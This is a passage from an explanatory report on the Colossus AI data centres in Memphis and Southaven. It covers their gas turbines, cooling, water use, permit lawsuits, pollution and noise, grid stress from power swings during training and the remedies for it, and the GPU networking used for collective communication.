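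SpaceX evidently intends to use both kinds of supply. It has a permit for 41 permanent turbines at Southaven with a combined capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, and Musk's figure for the TVA connection brings the total to about 2.2 gigawatts. If the 1.19 million Blackwell GPUs planned for the campus use as much power per chip as the first block, they would need about 2.6 gigawatts, excluding cooling. The company will have to find more power or install fewer chips than it has announced.

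Other developers are making the same choice. *How AI is powered* (2026), by the Better Data Center Project, a group critical of the trend, counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas generation dedicated to data centres. Much of what companies install first is simple-cycle equipment, which releases its hot exhaust into the air. A combined-cycle plant uses that heat to make steam for a second turbine, so it gets perhaps 50% more electricity from the same gas, but it takes much longer to build. The group estimates that 80% of the on-site capacity serving Anthropic, a tenant at both Memphis sites, is simple-cycle turbines and engines.

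### How liquid cooling works

Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat. Data centers have traditionally removed this heat by blowing cool air through the racks, which works well when each rack uses only a few tens of kilowatts. A rack of 64 H100s can draw about 80 kilowatts. SpaceX's figure of 210 megawatts for the 110,000 GPUs in the first block of Colossus 2 works out to about 137 kilowatts for each rack of 72.

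The amount of coolant a rack needs follows from a short formula:

*heat removed per second = volume of coolant per second × heat capacity per unit of volume × temperature rise*

A cubic metre of air absorbs about 1.2 kilojoules for each degree it warms, while a cubic metre of water absorbs about 4,180. Removing 137 kilowatts of heat with a 10-degree temperature rise would therefore take 11.4 cubic metres of air a second, or 3.3 litres of water. That much air would move through the front of a standard rack at more than 30 kilometres an hour. Doubling the airflow through the same rack also takes roughly eight times the fan power.

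Engineers can avoid the problem by spreading the chips out, and many H100 clusters use air cooling with only four servers in a rack. This is difficult with the newer racks, whose 72 GPUs share one NVLink network over copper cables. The cables work at these speeds only over a couple of metres, so the chips have to sit close together.

In a liquid-cooled cluster, the heat passes through three stages:

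1. A cold plate, a metal block with fine channels inside, sits directly on each GPU. Coolant flows through the channels and takes up the chip's heat.
2. Hoses carry the warm coolant to a coolant distribution unit. Inside it, thin metal walls separate the coolant from a second stream of water that circulates through the building. Heat crosses the walls but the liquids never mix, so the narrow channels on the chips receive only clean, treated coolant.
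3. Pipes take the building's water outdoors, where chillers or cooling towers release the heat and return the water cool.

At the first Colossus, the pump unit in each rack does the distribution unit's job. Kennedy also found fans in the servers to cool parts without cold plates, such as memory and power supplies. The warm air from the fans passes through a water-cooled radiator in the rack's rear door before it reaches the hall, so the halls need little conventional air conditioning.

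### Water use and the recycling plant

Pipes and cold plates use very little water once they are full, since the same liquid keeps circulating. A site's water consumption depends on the outdoor equipment. An air-cooled chiller, which has a compressor and fans like a household refrigerator, consumes almost no water but a lot of electricity. A cooling tower cools water by letting some of it evaporate. It uses less electricity, but the evaporated water has to be replaced.

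Evaporating a litre of water removes about 2.4 megajoules of heat. If cooling towers handled all the heat from a 150-megawatt cluster, they would evaporate about 62 litres a second, or 1.4 million US gallons a day. Operators must also drain off part of the water regularly because minerals build up in what remains, so total use might be close to 2 million gallons a day. Published estimates for Colossus reach more than 5 million gallons a day. By the same arithmetic, that is too much for the original cluster but about right for the enlarged one on a hot day, if it relied on towers alone. xAI started with many air-cooled chillers, so its early water use was probably well below this, and the cooling towers it began adding in 2025 will have raised it.

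Memphis draws its drinking water from an aquifer, and cooling does not need water of that quality. In September 2024 xAI filed preliminary plans for a plant that would clean wastewater from the neighbouring treatment works for reuse. The project also involved TVA and a nearby Nucor steel mill. In March 2025 local officials approved the sale of 13 acres for the plant, which was then expected to cost about $80 million.

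The plant was still unfinished when SpaceX disclosed its plans in 2026, and its cost had more than quadrupled by then. SpaceX's estimate of how much aquifer water the plant will save once it opens assumes that it will treat almost its full 10 million gallons every day. Colossus alone is unlikely to need that much, so the estimate presumably includes water for the plant's other users.

### The dispute over air permits

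In the United States, a large new source of air pollution normally needs a permit before construction begins. The permit can require pollution controls and limit total emissions. Both Memphis sites began with turbines that had no such permit, because local regulators treated them as temporary.

In Memphis, the Shelby County Health Department said it regulated gas-burning generators only if they stayed in one place for more than 364 days. The Tri-State Defender, a local newspaper, reported that more than 30 turbines ran on that basis. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and the local group Young, Gifted & Green appealed against the July 2025 permit for the 15 permanent turbines. The county's air pollution board rejected the appeal by six votes to one in December 2025, so the permit stands.

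Mississippi's environmental regulator used similar reasoning for Southaven. In July 2025 it told xAI that the turbines would be exempt because they were mobile (each sat on a trailer) and temporary (each would stay less than 12 months). Such exemptions make sense for construction machinery that moves from job to job, but a group of trailers that powers one data centre for most of a year is much closer to a power station.

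In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency revised its standards for new gas turbines and announced that large ones need permits even for temporary use. Mississippi's regulator still considered the existing turbines exempt in March, according to the Mississippi Free Press article *Mississippi Permit Board Grants xAI’s Request for 41 Southaven Gas Turbines*. In April the NAACP sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech under the Clean Air Act.

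xAI's main defence is that it relied on what the state had told it. As Stan reported in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026), Judge Debra Brown accepted on 30 October that the regulator had "fairly notified" the company of its view, but ruled that the view did not bind the court. Under the federal rules that Mississippi has adopted, she wrote, the plant is not a mobile source. She also rejected xAI's argument that the Constitution forbids such lawsuits by private groups.

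In June the Justice Department sided with xAI and asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that a shutdown would threaten AI innovation and national security. A Pentagon official stated under oath that xAI's Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), a statement from lawyers for the NAACP, reports that on 19 October the court let the government join the case but refused to dismiss it.

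The lawsuit is going ahead, and the court has not yet decided on penalties or ordered pollution controls. The NAACP wants up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines in the complaint as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day. By Cleanview's estimate, 946 megawatts could earn $26 million or more a day, so an order to install controls or stop the turbines would matter more to SpaceX than a fine.

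The 41 permanent turbines have a separate permit, which a state board approved unanimously in March 2026. In April, the NAACP (2026) announced an appeal with two other groups. The board upheld its decision after a hearing on 9 and 10 November (Ireland, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*, 2026). SpaceX can therefore keep building the permanent plant while the court considers whether the temporary one was legal.

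The company promised to remove the temporary turbines in an agreement with the state regulator, and said it was already removing them rapidly (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). The other open permit case concerns stormwater at the Southaven building sites. The company is cooperating with the state to settle it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges* (2026).

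### How much the turbines pollute

The main pollutants in dispute are nitrogen oxides, which form when a flame is hot enough for nitrogen and oxygen in the air to combine. In sunlight they help produce smog, which can worsen asthma and other lung diseases. All the published totals are estimates of what the turbines could emit in a year, not measurements of their emissions, and most come from xAI's opponents.

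| Turbines | Capacity | Possible emissions per year | Tons per MW | Origin of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 at Colossus 1, April 2025 | 422 MW | 1,200–2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides | 2.8–4.7 | Southern Environmental Law Center, from manufacturers' data |
| 27 at Southaven | 495 MW | 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides | 3.4 | NAACP's complaint |
| All temporary turbines at Southaven | 1,775 MW | More than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides | 2.8 or more | Lawyers for the NAACP |
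| 41 permanent turbines | 1,200 MW | Over 1,300 tons of harmful pollutants | 1.1 | xAI's permit application |

The opponents' estimates are reasonably consistent when adjusted for fleet size. Actual emissions were probably lower, because some turbines are always in reserve and the number at Southaven grew over the year. By the company's figures, the permanent plant would emit less than half as much per megawatt, even though its total includes pollutants other than nitrogen oxides. This is the best evidence that permits make a practical difference, since cleaner equipment was available and the temporary exemption let xAI start without it.

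Permits do less to limit carbon dioxide. Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* reports from the same application that the 41 turbines could emit more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. If they ran at full output all year, that would be about 1,140 pounds per megawatt-hour, about 50% more than the US grid average of 767. A grid connection does not eliminate these emissions either. Better Data Center Project argues that gas and coal plants meet most of the extra demand in the short term, and TVA's long-term plan drops new wind power and most new solar.

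### Noise in Southaven

For people living near the plant, the most immediate problem is the noise. Gaffney describes a constant drone, like an aeroplane taking off and never leaving, that a $7 million sound wall does little to muffle. One family she interviewed said it kept their children awake, but they did not think they could afford to move from the house they had bought for $79,000. CBS News' *Mississippi homeowners blame a noisy data center plant for sleepless nights* reports that residents complained of migraines and ringing ears, and that the mayor advised them to consider selling.

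Three residents of DeSoto County, which includes Southaven, sued in June 2026, as WCBI's *Class action lawsuit filed over xAI facility noise in Southaven* (2026) reports. They say the plant has reduced the value of their homes and their quality of life. Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises* describes the case as a proposed federal class action, so a judge must approve the class before the plaintiffs can represent their neighbours. It is unclear whether a judge has done so.

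The noise case does not depend on the air permits, because a plant can meet every emission limit and still be too loud for nearby residents. Removing the trailers should help, but the 41 permanent turbines will be on the same site and are designed to run continuously.

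## Rapid swings in power demand

During synchronous training, all the GPUs in a cluster calculate at the same time and then wait while they exchange results, so the whole site's power demand rises when they calculate and falls when they wait. A town's demand, by contrast, changes slowly because its households and machines switch on and off at different times.

*EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, Stanford, 2026) reports that an H100's power drops by 80% within milliseconds when it stops calculating to communicate. If 100,000 chips were all working on one job at their rated 700 watts and paused together, their combined power would fall from 70 megawatts to 14. The rest of the equipment would keep running, and if its demand stayed constant, the cluster's total IT power would fall from 139 megawatts to 83.

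Real swings are usually smaller, because engineers try to overlap communication with calculation. In a Meta study, *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) also found that GPUs reach peak power some milliseconds apart even in synchronous training. Tesla's *Battery Storage Applications at Data Centers* (2025), a slide deck for Texas grid planners, quotes Musk as saying in August 2024 that power demand in Memphis shifted by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second. Epoch AI estimates that 25,000 GPUs were running there that month. An 80% drop in power across all of them would be 14 megawatts, so Musk's figure is consistent with the Stanford one.

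The swings come at several speeds. Tesla describes fast swings, at 5 to 30 per second, and slow ones that each take one to ten seconds. Brief pauses within a training step cause the fast swings, and longer exchanges, such as adding up gradients, cause slower ones. In the H100 recording the Stanford team used, the deepest dips come every 22 seconds, close to the 20-second training step on Meta's cluster.

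Demand can change most abruptly when a job crashes. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026), a follow-up by the Stanford team, shows a fault cutting a 40-megawatt cluster's demand by up to 193.7 megawatts a second. At that rate, the cluster would lose 80% of its load in a sixth of a second. A 200-megawatt gas turbine that grid operators use for balancing can change its output by about 0.5 megawatts a second, so it would need more than a minute to match that drop.

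### Effects on generators and the grid

A generator in a conventional power plant is a heavy spinning magnet, and its speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, which is 60 cycles a second (60 hertz) in North America. When demand drops suddenly, the turbine keeps pushing as hard as before, so the generator speeds up and the frequency rises. When demand jumps, the frequency falls. Until the controls react, only the momentum of the spinning machines slows the change:

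*change in frequency per second = 60 × power imbalance ÷ (2 × H × generating capacity)*

The inertia constant, H, is the number of seconds that generators could run at full output on the energy stored in their spinning parts. Four seconds is a reasonable value for gas turbines. On a grid with 60,000 megawatts of such generators running, a 56-megawatt drop in demand would raise the frequency by 0.007 hertz a second. At a site with 150 megawatts of its own turbines and no grid connection, the same drop would raise it by 2.8 hertz a second, taking it outside the normal US range of 59.9 to 60.1 hertz in about 0.04 seconds. Colossus was roughly in this position in its first months, when leased turbines supplied most of its power and a small group of machines had to absorb the full swings.

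A small swing can still disturb a large grid if it repeats at the wrong rate. Groups of generators naturally oscillate against each other, and each generator's shaft twists back and forth at its own frequencies. A load that fluctuates in time with one of these movements adds a little energy to it every cycle, which is called resonance. *Grid-Forming E-STATCOMs for Stable Integration of Large-Scale Data Centers* (2026) puts the shaft frequencies typically between 5 and just over 30 hertz, which is also the range of the fast training swings. Even small twists can cause metal fatigue if they go on long enough. The study demonstrates the resonance in a simulation of a data centre that alternates between 60% and 100% of its power 16 times a second.

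There is less evidence from real grids, and much of it concerns faulty power equipment rather than training. *From Grid to Chip* (2026), a review, lists a 2023 case in which a data centre's power electronics accidentally cycled once a second and repeatedly set off an 11-hertz oscillation in the grid. A slower pulse can do this if it is abrupt, because it then also contains components at multiples of its own frequency. In a 2022 case in Virginia, the control system of an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), the battery unit that carries servers through short outages, became unstable and produced a sustained oscillation at 14.7 hertz. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that the local utility, Dominion Energy, traced a 14.7-hertz oscillation, probably the same one, to a single campus.

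*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) makes a more direct link to AI work, citing grid monitoring reports that connect AI data centres with oscillations near 1 hertz. But its own analysis uses a model of the load because operators had not published measurements from their newest sites. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) also relies on modelled load patterns. The physics is well understood, but there is little public evidence of how often training runs disturb a grid.

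### Broken cranks and cracked turbines

There are more reports of damage at the data centres themselves. *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation that Fortune published in August, draws on interviews with more than three dozen power specialists, almost all of whom said the physical stress was evident. Several said cranks had broken off small gas engines at data centres. The head of a fuel-cell company said turbines had cracked at much smaller sites in the UK. Operators have had to replace some smoothing batteries within months or even weeks.

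One unnamed person told Malik that gas turbines at Colossus had developed cracks and that batteries there now reduce the strain. SpaceX did not respond to the article. The claim is plausible, since Musk had already described the swings and the site had leased many turbines. But heat, age and poor maintenance also crack turbines, and a single anonymous account can't establish the cause. Some of the named specialists sell equipment that smooths power, so they have a reason to emphasize the problem.

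Lost computing time can cost more than the broken parts. A person who works on financing data centres told Malik that some run only about 80% of the time, though lenders had assumed they would run continuously. Each percentage point of downtime at a one-gigawatt site costs about $100 million a year, based on Cleanview's estimate of at least $10 million a year per megawatt. The developers of a 2.67-gigawatt campus in West Texas have delayed their first power delivery from 2027 to 2028 to allow more time for engineering.

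### Filler computation

While training Llama 3, Meta saw its power demand swing by tens of megawatts. The quickest remedy is to give GPUs dummy calculations whenever they would otherwise wait, which keeps demand steady. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) describes "pytorch_no_powerplant_blowup", a setting that engineers added to PyTorch, a widely used programming framework for AI, to generate this dummy work.

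Ardestani and colleagues give the most detailed account of filler on a large cluster. Their cluster has 83,000 GB200 GPUs in five buildings, with 150 megawatts of power in total. They considered switching the filler on only when power dipped, but that would have required major changes to PyTorch, and their power sensors were too slow to trigger it from outside, so they let it run all the time. The filler is a stream of multiplications that takes up none of the GPU's main memory or cache. It times its own instructions. A delay means the training job needs that part of the chip, so the filler stops using it.

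With the filler on, the training pulses disappeared from the power readings of a cluster that filled a whole region, Meta's term for a group of neighbouring buildings. Training slowed by less than 3%, equivalent to losing at most about 2,500 of the 83,000 GPUs. The filler also uses electricity, up to 800 watts per GPU or 66 megawatts across the cluster. If it drew that much a tenth of the time, it would use about 58,000 megawatt-hours a year, costing $5.8 million at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. For a one-gigawatt site, the cost would be almost $40 million a year, in line with the "tens of millions" that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate. Smoothing can also interfere with training in less predictable ways. In one of Meta's recovery tests, a power smoother caused a 45-second stall.

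Most of Meta's study deals with a slower problem, how to get the most computing out of a fixed 150 megawatts. In simulations, lowering a GB200's power limit from 1,200 watts to 1,000 slowed it by only 5%, so Meta planned for 960 watts and installed more chips, which raised total output by about 10%. After measuring real racks, it raised the limit to 1,020 watts and gained another 2%. A program called Dimmer added roughly 2% more by using power that would otherwise have stayed in reserve. When a switchboard or panel nears 97% of its capacity, Dimmer lowers the limits of the GPUs it feeds. Dimmer averages its readings over seven seconds, which is safe because circuit breakers tolerate short overloads. But this is much too slow to catch a swing within a training step, so Dimmer can't replace the filler.

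### Controls and storage in the hardware

Newer GPUs have some of these controls built in. *Power stabilization for AI training datacenters* (BrijeshW, 2025), a Microsoft post, describes a feature the company developed with Nvidia for the GB200 that sets a minimum power level and limits how fast power can change, with almost no effect on training speed. The GB300 goes further, according to Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*. When a job starts, a controller caps each GPU's power and gradually raises the cap. When a job stops, the GPU keeps drawing power and then tapers off. Both versions still waste energy, and Microsoft warns that existing hardware may not meet the strictest grid limits.

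Storage wastes much less, because it saves the energy from each lull for the next burst. Capacitors take up about half the space in the GB300's power supplies and can hold 65 joules per GPU. Nvidia tested these supplies while training a language model and found that they cut peak demand from the grid by 30%. If a GPU's power draw falls by 1,000 watts, the capacitors can absorb the difference for 65 milliseconds, which is long enough for the fast dips within a training step but not for a pause of a second or more.

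EasyRider covers longer pauses by adding a battery to each rack. A filter made of coils and capacitors absorbs the fastest fluctuations, and a converter holds the rack's voltage constant. The battery charges when the rack's demand falls and discharges when it rises. Its control circuit responds directly to the current, so it doesn't depend on the training software to announce a pause. After a sudden drop, the power that the rack takes from the grid declines along a curve:

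*grid power after t seconds = new level + size of drop × e^(−βt)*

The constant β limits how fast grid power can change. With the team's value of 0.1, grid power never changes by more than 10% of the rack's rated power per second and takes about 30 seconds to settle. The battery has to absorb energy equal to the size of the drop divided by β. For the 56-megawatt swing of 100,000 H100s, that is 560 megajoules, or 156 kilowatt-hours, about 4% of a single Tesla Megapack's capacity. The batteries need to be large mainly because they have to absorb power so quickly. At Tesla's figure of 2 megawatts each, absorbing 56 megawatts would take 28 Megapacks.

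The Stanford team built a 10-kilowatt prototype, far smaller than a modern rack. They tested it on the H100 recording and on a profile from two old GPUs training a small language model, and its power never changed faster than the limit. On the second profile, it used 19% less energy than filler did. That figure probably overstates the battery's advantage, because much of the difference came from the filler's warm-up period, which would hardly matter in a run lasting months.

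The parts cost about $3,500, or 35 cents a watt. Equipping the first 100,000 GPUs at Colossus at that price would cost about $49 million, less than 1% of Epoch AI's estimate for that stage. Because each swing uses less than 1% of the battery's capacity, an ageing model predicts that it would last 60 years under the swings in the H100 recording and about a decade under harsher ones. Tesla estimates that an ordinary UPS battery would last only about a year if it also had to smooth training. Tesla sells the alternative, so it has an interest in the comparison, but its estimate is consistent with the early replacements that Malik reports.

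### Site batteries

The Memphis sites use large batteries. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries* reports 150 megawatts of Tesla Megapack batteries at Colossus and describes them as backup power. Tesla says they are used there for load smoothing and demand response, another term for curtailment. It also says Megapacks can remove more than 70% of the variation in demand, and that in tests above 25 megawatts they steadied a generator's power, frequency and bearings.

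A two-hour, 100-megawatt battery costs $38 million to $80 million, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. That is a lot to pay for smoothing alone, but the same battery can also supply backup power and help a site get a grid connection sooner. The 720 Megapacks visible at Colossus 2 in July could supply or absorb about 1,400 megawatts if they are the two-hour type. That is more than the site's entire IT power in late November, so they should be able to handle any swing the GPUs produce.

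Jensen and colleagues object that a site battery protects the grid but not the wiring inside the buildings, which still carries every swing. If the site battery's controls fail, the grid is also exposed to the whole site's swings, whereas a failed rack battery exposes it to only one rack's. Microsoft favours using storage for the regular swings and GPU controls for starts, stops and moments when the storage runs out.

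| Remedy | Best suited to | Main cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler computation | Dips during a run | Under 3% of training speed at Meta, plus electricity | In use |
| Power floors and ramp limits in the GPU | Starts and stops | Wasted energy | On sale in GB200 and GB300 racks |
| Capacitors in the power supply | Dips of up to about 60 milliseconds | Half the space in each supply | On sale in GB300 racks |
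| Rack battery (EasyRider) | Dips, starts, stops and crashes | About $35 million per 100 MW, parts only | 10-kilowatt prototype |
| Site battery | Slow swings, partly fast ones | $38–80 million per 100 MW | In use at Colossus |
| E-STATCOM, a grid device with fast storage | Fast swings | No published price for this use | Simulation for AI loads |

### What grid operators require

The firmest new rules address a different danger, that data centres will all disconnect from the grid at once. In July 2024 a faulty transmission line in Northern Virginia made the voltage dip repeatedly, and 60 data centres switched to backup power. Their equipment protected the servers as intended, but the grid suddenly lost 1.5 gigawatts of demand. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, has calculated that a sudden loss of more than about 2.6 gigawatts of demand could set off cascading blackouts there.

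Texas now requires large computing sites to stay connected through short disturbances. The rule, set out in ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026), took effect on 1 August. If the voltage falls to between 80% and 90% of normal, a site must keep drawing power for at least two seconds. It may cut its demand during deeper dips, but it must return to 90% of its earlier level within two seconds of the voltage recovering. A site that fails must find the cause and fix it, and ERCOT can disconnect it if the risk is imminent. Sites running by 14 November 2025 are exempt unless they make major changes, as are many that had signed connection agreements by then. Technology companies say the rule could cost them billions of dollars, according to E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*.

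The Texas rule doesn't limit the swings of normal training, and it doesn't apply in Memphis. Individual utilities set most of the limits on swings. Microsoft's post lists three kinds: how fast demand may ramp up or down, how far it may fluctuate over short periods, and how large its oscillations may be at critical frequencies, for example between 0.1 and 20 hertz. Alberta's grid operator proposed ramp limits for data centres in a 2025 draft. ESIG's *Integrating large loads performance requirements*, a presentation from an association of grid engineers, recommends limits on ramps and repeated cycling, but its recommendations are not binding.

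North America's reliability regulator, NERC, issued a rare top-level alert in May 2026. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that it had seen large drops in demand and significant oscillations develop within seconds, too fast for operators to respond. The alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), sets out seven actions for grid companies, which face no penalty for ignoring them. One is to collect each site's maximum ramp rate in megawatts per minute, a unit too coarse to show a one-second dip. Another is to install fast recorders at data centres, which could supply the measurements that researchers lack. NERC is also preparing mandatory standards, which federal energy regulators would have to approve, according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*.

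## The network that makes the chips act as one machine

When GPUs pause during a training step, they are usually waiting for data from other GPUs. The network determines how long they wait, and therefore how much of the cluster's computing capacity is used for training. In large clusters, very fast links connect GPUs in groups no larger than a rack, and slower links connect all the racks.

### Fast links inside a rack, slower ones outside

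GPUs in the same server or rack communicate over NVLink, which lets one chip read and write another's memory directly. On a Blackwell GPU, NVLink carries 900 gigabytes a second in each direction, according to *Zero-SM NCCL* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study by Nvidia and ETH Zurich. Data going to another rack has to pass through a network card, optical fibre and one or more switches. The card commonly runs at 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second. A Blackwell GPU with such a card can send data 18 times faster to a chip in its own rack than to one in another rack.

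At the first Colossus, each GPU has its own 400-gigabit network card. A ninth card in each server connects the ordinary processors to a separate network, so their traffic doesn't compete with the GPUs'. Kennedy adds up the nine links and gets 3.6 terabits a second per server. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* gives 2.8 terabits without explaining the difference. The same page gives the cluster's size as both 180,000 and 200,000 GPUs, so Kennedy's count of the links is probably more reliable.

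The cards use remote direct memory access (RDMA). In ordinary networking, a computer copies data from a program's memory into its networking software before sending it, and the receiving computer copies it again on arrival. With RDMA, the sending card reads data directly from one GPU's memory and the receiving card writes it directly into another's, so the computers' main processors do not have to handle it. InfiniBand, which became standard in scientific supercomputers, has always worked this way. Ethernet, the network technology used in offices and most data centres, needs an extension called RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE) to do the same.

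### Why the switches come in layers

No switch has enough ports for 100,000 GPUs, so engineers arrange switches in layers. The usual arrangement is a Clos network, named after a telephone engineer of the 1950s. Each bottom switch uses half its ports for GPUs and half for links to the layer above. Each top switch has one link to every bottom switch, so there are many routes between any two GPUs. If every switch has *k* ports, there can be *k* bottom switches with *k*/2 GPUs each:

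*largest two-layer network = k × k/2 = k²/2 GPUs*

A third layer raises the limit to *k*³/4. Each switch at Colossus can handle 51.2 terabits a second, according to Nvidia's specification, which is enough for 128 ports at 400 gigabits a second each. Two layers of these switches could connect only 8,192 GPUs, while the three layers Colossus has could connect about 524,000.

A network built to this formula has as much capacity going up from each switch as coming in from below, so all the GPUs can send at full speed at once. This takes many cables and switches, so engineers can save money by installing fewer links towards the top, which is called over-subscription. At a ratio of 1:7, the links leaving a group of GPUs can carry only a seventh of what the group could send.

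### Meta's network

*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the network that Meta built for Llama 4. Each building has three layers of switches. The first connects the GPUs in a rack, the second connects the racks in a large group called an AI zone, and the third connects the zones. The third-layer switches in each building have direct links to those in every other building. Meta can therefore add buildings one at a time, and all the GPUs stay on one RoCE network.

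For Llama 3, the over-subscription between zones was 1:7. Meta cut it to 1:2.8 for the larger network, and the same ratio applies between buildings. If each GPU has a 50-gigabyte-per-second link and all of them send to other zones at once, each gets about 18 gigabytes a second at the new ratio, compared with about 7 at the old one.

Distance also adds latency, the delay before data starts to arrive. Each extra switch takes time to forward the data, and longer cables add further delay. Meta gives its figures relative to the delay between two GPUs in the same rack.

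| Path between two GPUs | Latency (same rack = 1) | Main work Meta places there |
|---|---|---|
| Same server, over NVLink | – | Tensor parallelism |
| Same rack | 1 | Tensor parallelism that spans two servers |
| Different racks, same zone | 7 | Expert and pipeline parallelism, fetching of weights |
| Different zones, same building | 15 | Some pipeline stages, some gradient exchange |
| Different buildings | 30 | Gradient exchange between replicas |

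The order follows from how often each method exchanges data. With tensor parallelism, a long delay would recur thousands of times in a training step. Pipeline stages can partly hide a delay by working on another piece of the batch. The gradient exchange happens only once per step, so even 30 times the latency makes little difference. That exchange moves a lot of data, however, so the over-subscription ratio matters more for it than the delay.

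Meta's scheduling software puts GPUs that communicate often close together, and engineers can specify how many GPUs a job gets in each rack, zone and building. Meta also reduced the time GPUs spend waiting for data in tensor parallelism by having each GPU start multiplying as soon as the first piece arrives, while the rest are still on their way. In a test on one server, this cut the total time for calculation and communication by about 36%. The method also works across two servers, even though the link between them is about eight times slower than NVLink, because each GPU can work on the pieces from its own server in the meantime.

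### How ring all-reduce works

Replicas add up their gradients with all-reduce, and Meta does this in a ring. Suppose that *N* GPUs each hold a list of gradients, *S* bytes long, and that all of them need the sum of the *N* lists. Each GPU divides its list into *N* equal chunks and sends data only to the next GPU in the ring. The operation has two phases:

1. In the first phase, reduce-scatter, each GPU sends one chunk to its neighbour, which adds it to its own copy of that chunk. In the next round the neighbour passes on the chunk it has just added to. After *N* − 1 rounds, every GPU holds the finished sum for one chunk.
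2. In the second phase, all-gather, the finished chunks travel round the ring. Each GPU stores a copy of what it receives and passes it on. After another *N* − 1 rounds, every GPU has all the sums.

Each GPU sends *S*/*N* bytes in each of 2(*N* − 1) rounds. If its link carries *B* bytes a second, then:

*time = 2(N − 1)/N × S/B*

With 12 replicas, 500 megabytes of gradients per GPU and links of 50 gigabytes a second, the first factor is 22/12, or 1.83, and *S*/*B* is 10 milliseconds, so the exchange takes about 18 milliseconds. The first factor never exceeds 2, however many GPUs join, so a longer ring hardly increases the amount of data each GPU has to send.

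These numbers are realistic for Meta. A model with two trillion parameters and two bytes per gradient has 4 terabytes of gradients, or 488 megabytes for each of the 8,192 GPUs in a replica. Each GPU forms a ring with the GPUs that hold the same part of the model in the other 11 replicas, so 8,192 rings run at the same time and share the upper links. If all of that traffic has to leave its zone, the 1:2.8 ratio lengthens the exchange to about 51 milliseconds, and a 1:7 ratio would have lengthened it to 128 milliseconds. Even 128 milliseconds is less than 1% of a 20-second step, and the GPUs can do much of the exchange while they are still calculating. The 1:2.8 ratio probably helps more with traffic inside a replica that has to cross zones.

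The formula leaves out latency, which delays every round. If a round took an extra 100 microseconds, the 22 rounds would add 2.2 milliseconds. That is tolerable with 12 replicas, but a ring of 1,000 GPUs would need 1,998 rounds, which would add 200 milliseconds. When many GPUs take part, Si and colleagues therefore use methods such as recursive doubling. Each GPU swaps everything it has collected with one partner, then with another, doubling its data each time, so 1,024 GPUs can share their data in 10 rounds. On Meta's over-subscribed network, this worked best when GPUs swapped with their farthest partners first, presumably because the first messages are the smallest.

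A ring also helps with gradients that cross buildings because each GPU communicates with only two others, which keeps the amount of data in transit predictable. Meta built its own version of the ring all-reduce, which can continue when a replica fails.

### What NCCLX changes

Most training programs use NCCL, Nvidia's communication library, for these exchanges. When Meta tried it at the scale of Llama 4, it found that NCCL runs the exchange largely on the GPU, using some of the compute units that training needs, and copies the data an extra time at each end. The sending GPU copies a chunk into a special buffer, the network card sends the chunk to a matching buffer on the other GPU, and that GPU copies it to where the program needs it. The chunks are small, from 128 to 512 kilobytes, and each needs a go-ahead from the receiver. On a long path, the link can sit idle while the sender waits.

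Meta's replacement, NCCLX, moves control of the transfer to a thread on an ordinary processor, while a very small program on the GPU keeps the transfer in the right order with the calculations. The network card reads the data from its original place and writes it directly to its destination, so the buffers are unnecessary. For messages of 1 to 128 megabytes between two GPUs, NCCLX was 1.09 to 2.7 times as fast as NCCL's method with copying. NCCL also has a mode without copying that was about as fast as NCCLX, but Meta couldn't use it in production because it didn't work well with PyTorch's memory management.

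The buffers had limited how much the cards could send at once, and without them the cards could send enough to build up queues in the switches. NCCLX therefore divides each message into segments and limits how many can be in transit. The limit is higher for distant GPUs, because more data has to be in transit on a long path before the first confirmation comes back. Together with changes to the switches, this reduced the queues to about a tenth of their size during Llama 3 training.

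Si and colleagues report that NCCLX shortened Llama 4's training steps by up to 12% compared with NCCL. In that best case, a cluster would complete almost 14% more steps a day. For Meta's 98,304 GPUs, that is like adding about 13,000 GPUs. NCCLX also starts up much faster, which matters most when a run has to restart.

NCCLX still uses a little of the GPU to keep operations in order, and He and colleagues eliminated even that use for some operations. Communication has taken up more of the GPU as links have become faster. NCCL needed 8 of a GPU's compute units to use NVLink fully on Nvidia's Pascal generation, introduced in 2016, and it needs 32 on Blackwell. In one test on Blackwell GPUs, NCCL's older method slowed simultaneous matrix multiplications by 33%, while the new method slowed them by 4%. The gains in full training runs were smaller, at most 3.5% when GPUs fetched slices of the weights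 from each other and up to 15% for pipelines. The new method is slower for small messages. It also can't yet perform all-reduce, because the hardware that moves the data can't add numbers.

### Colossus and the 95% claim

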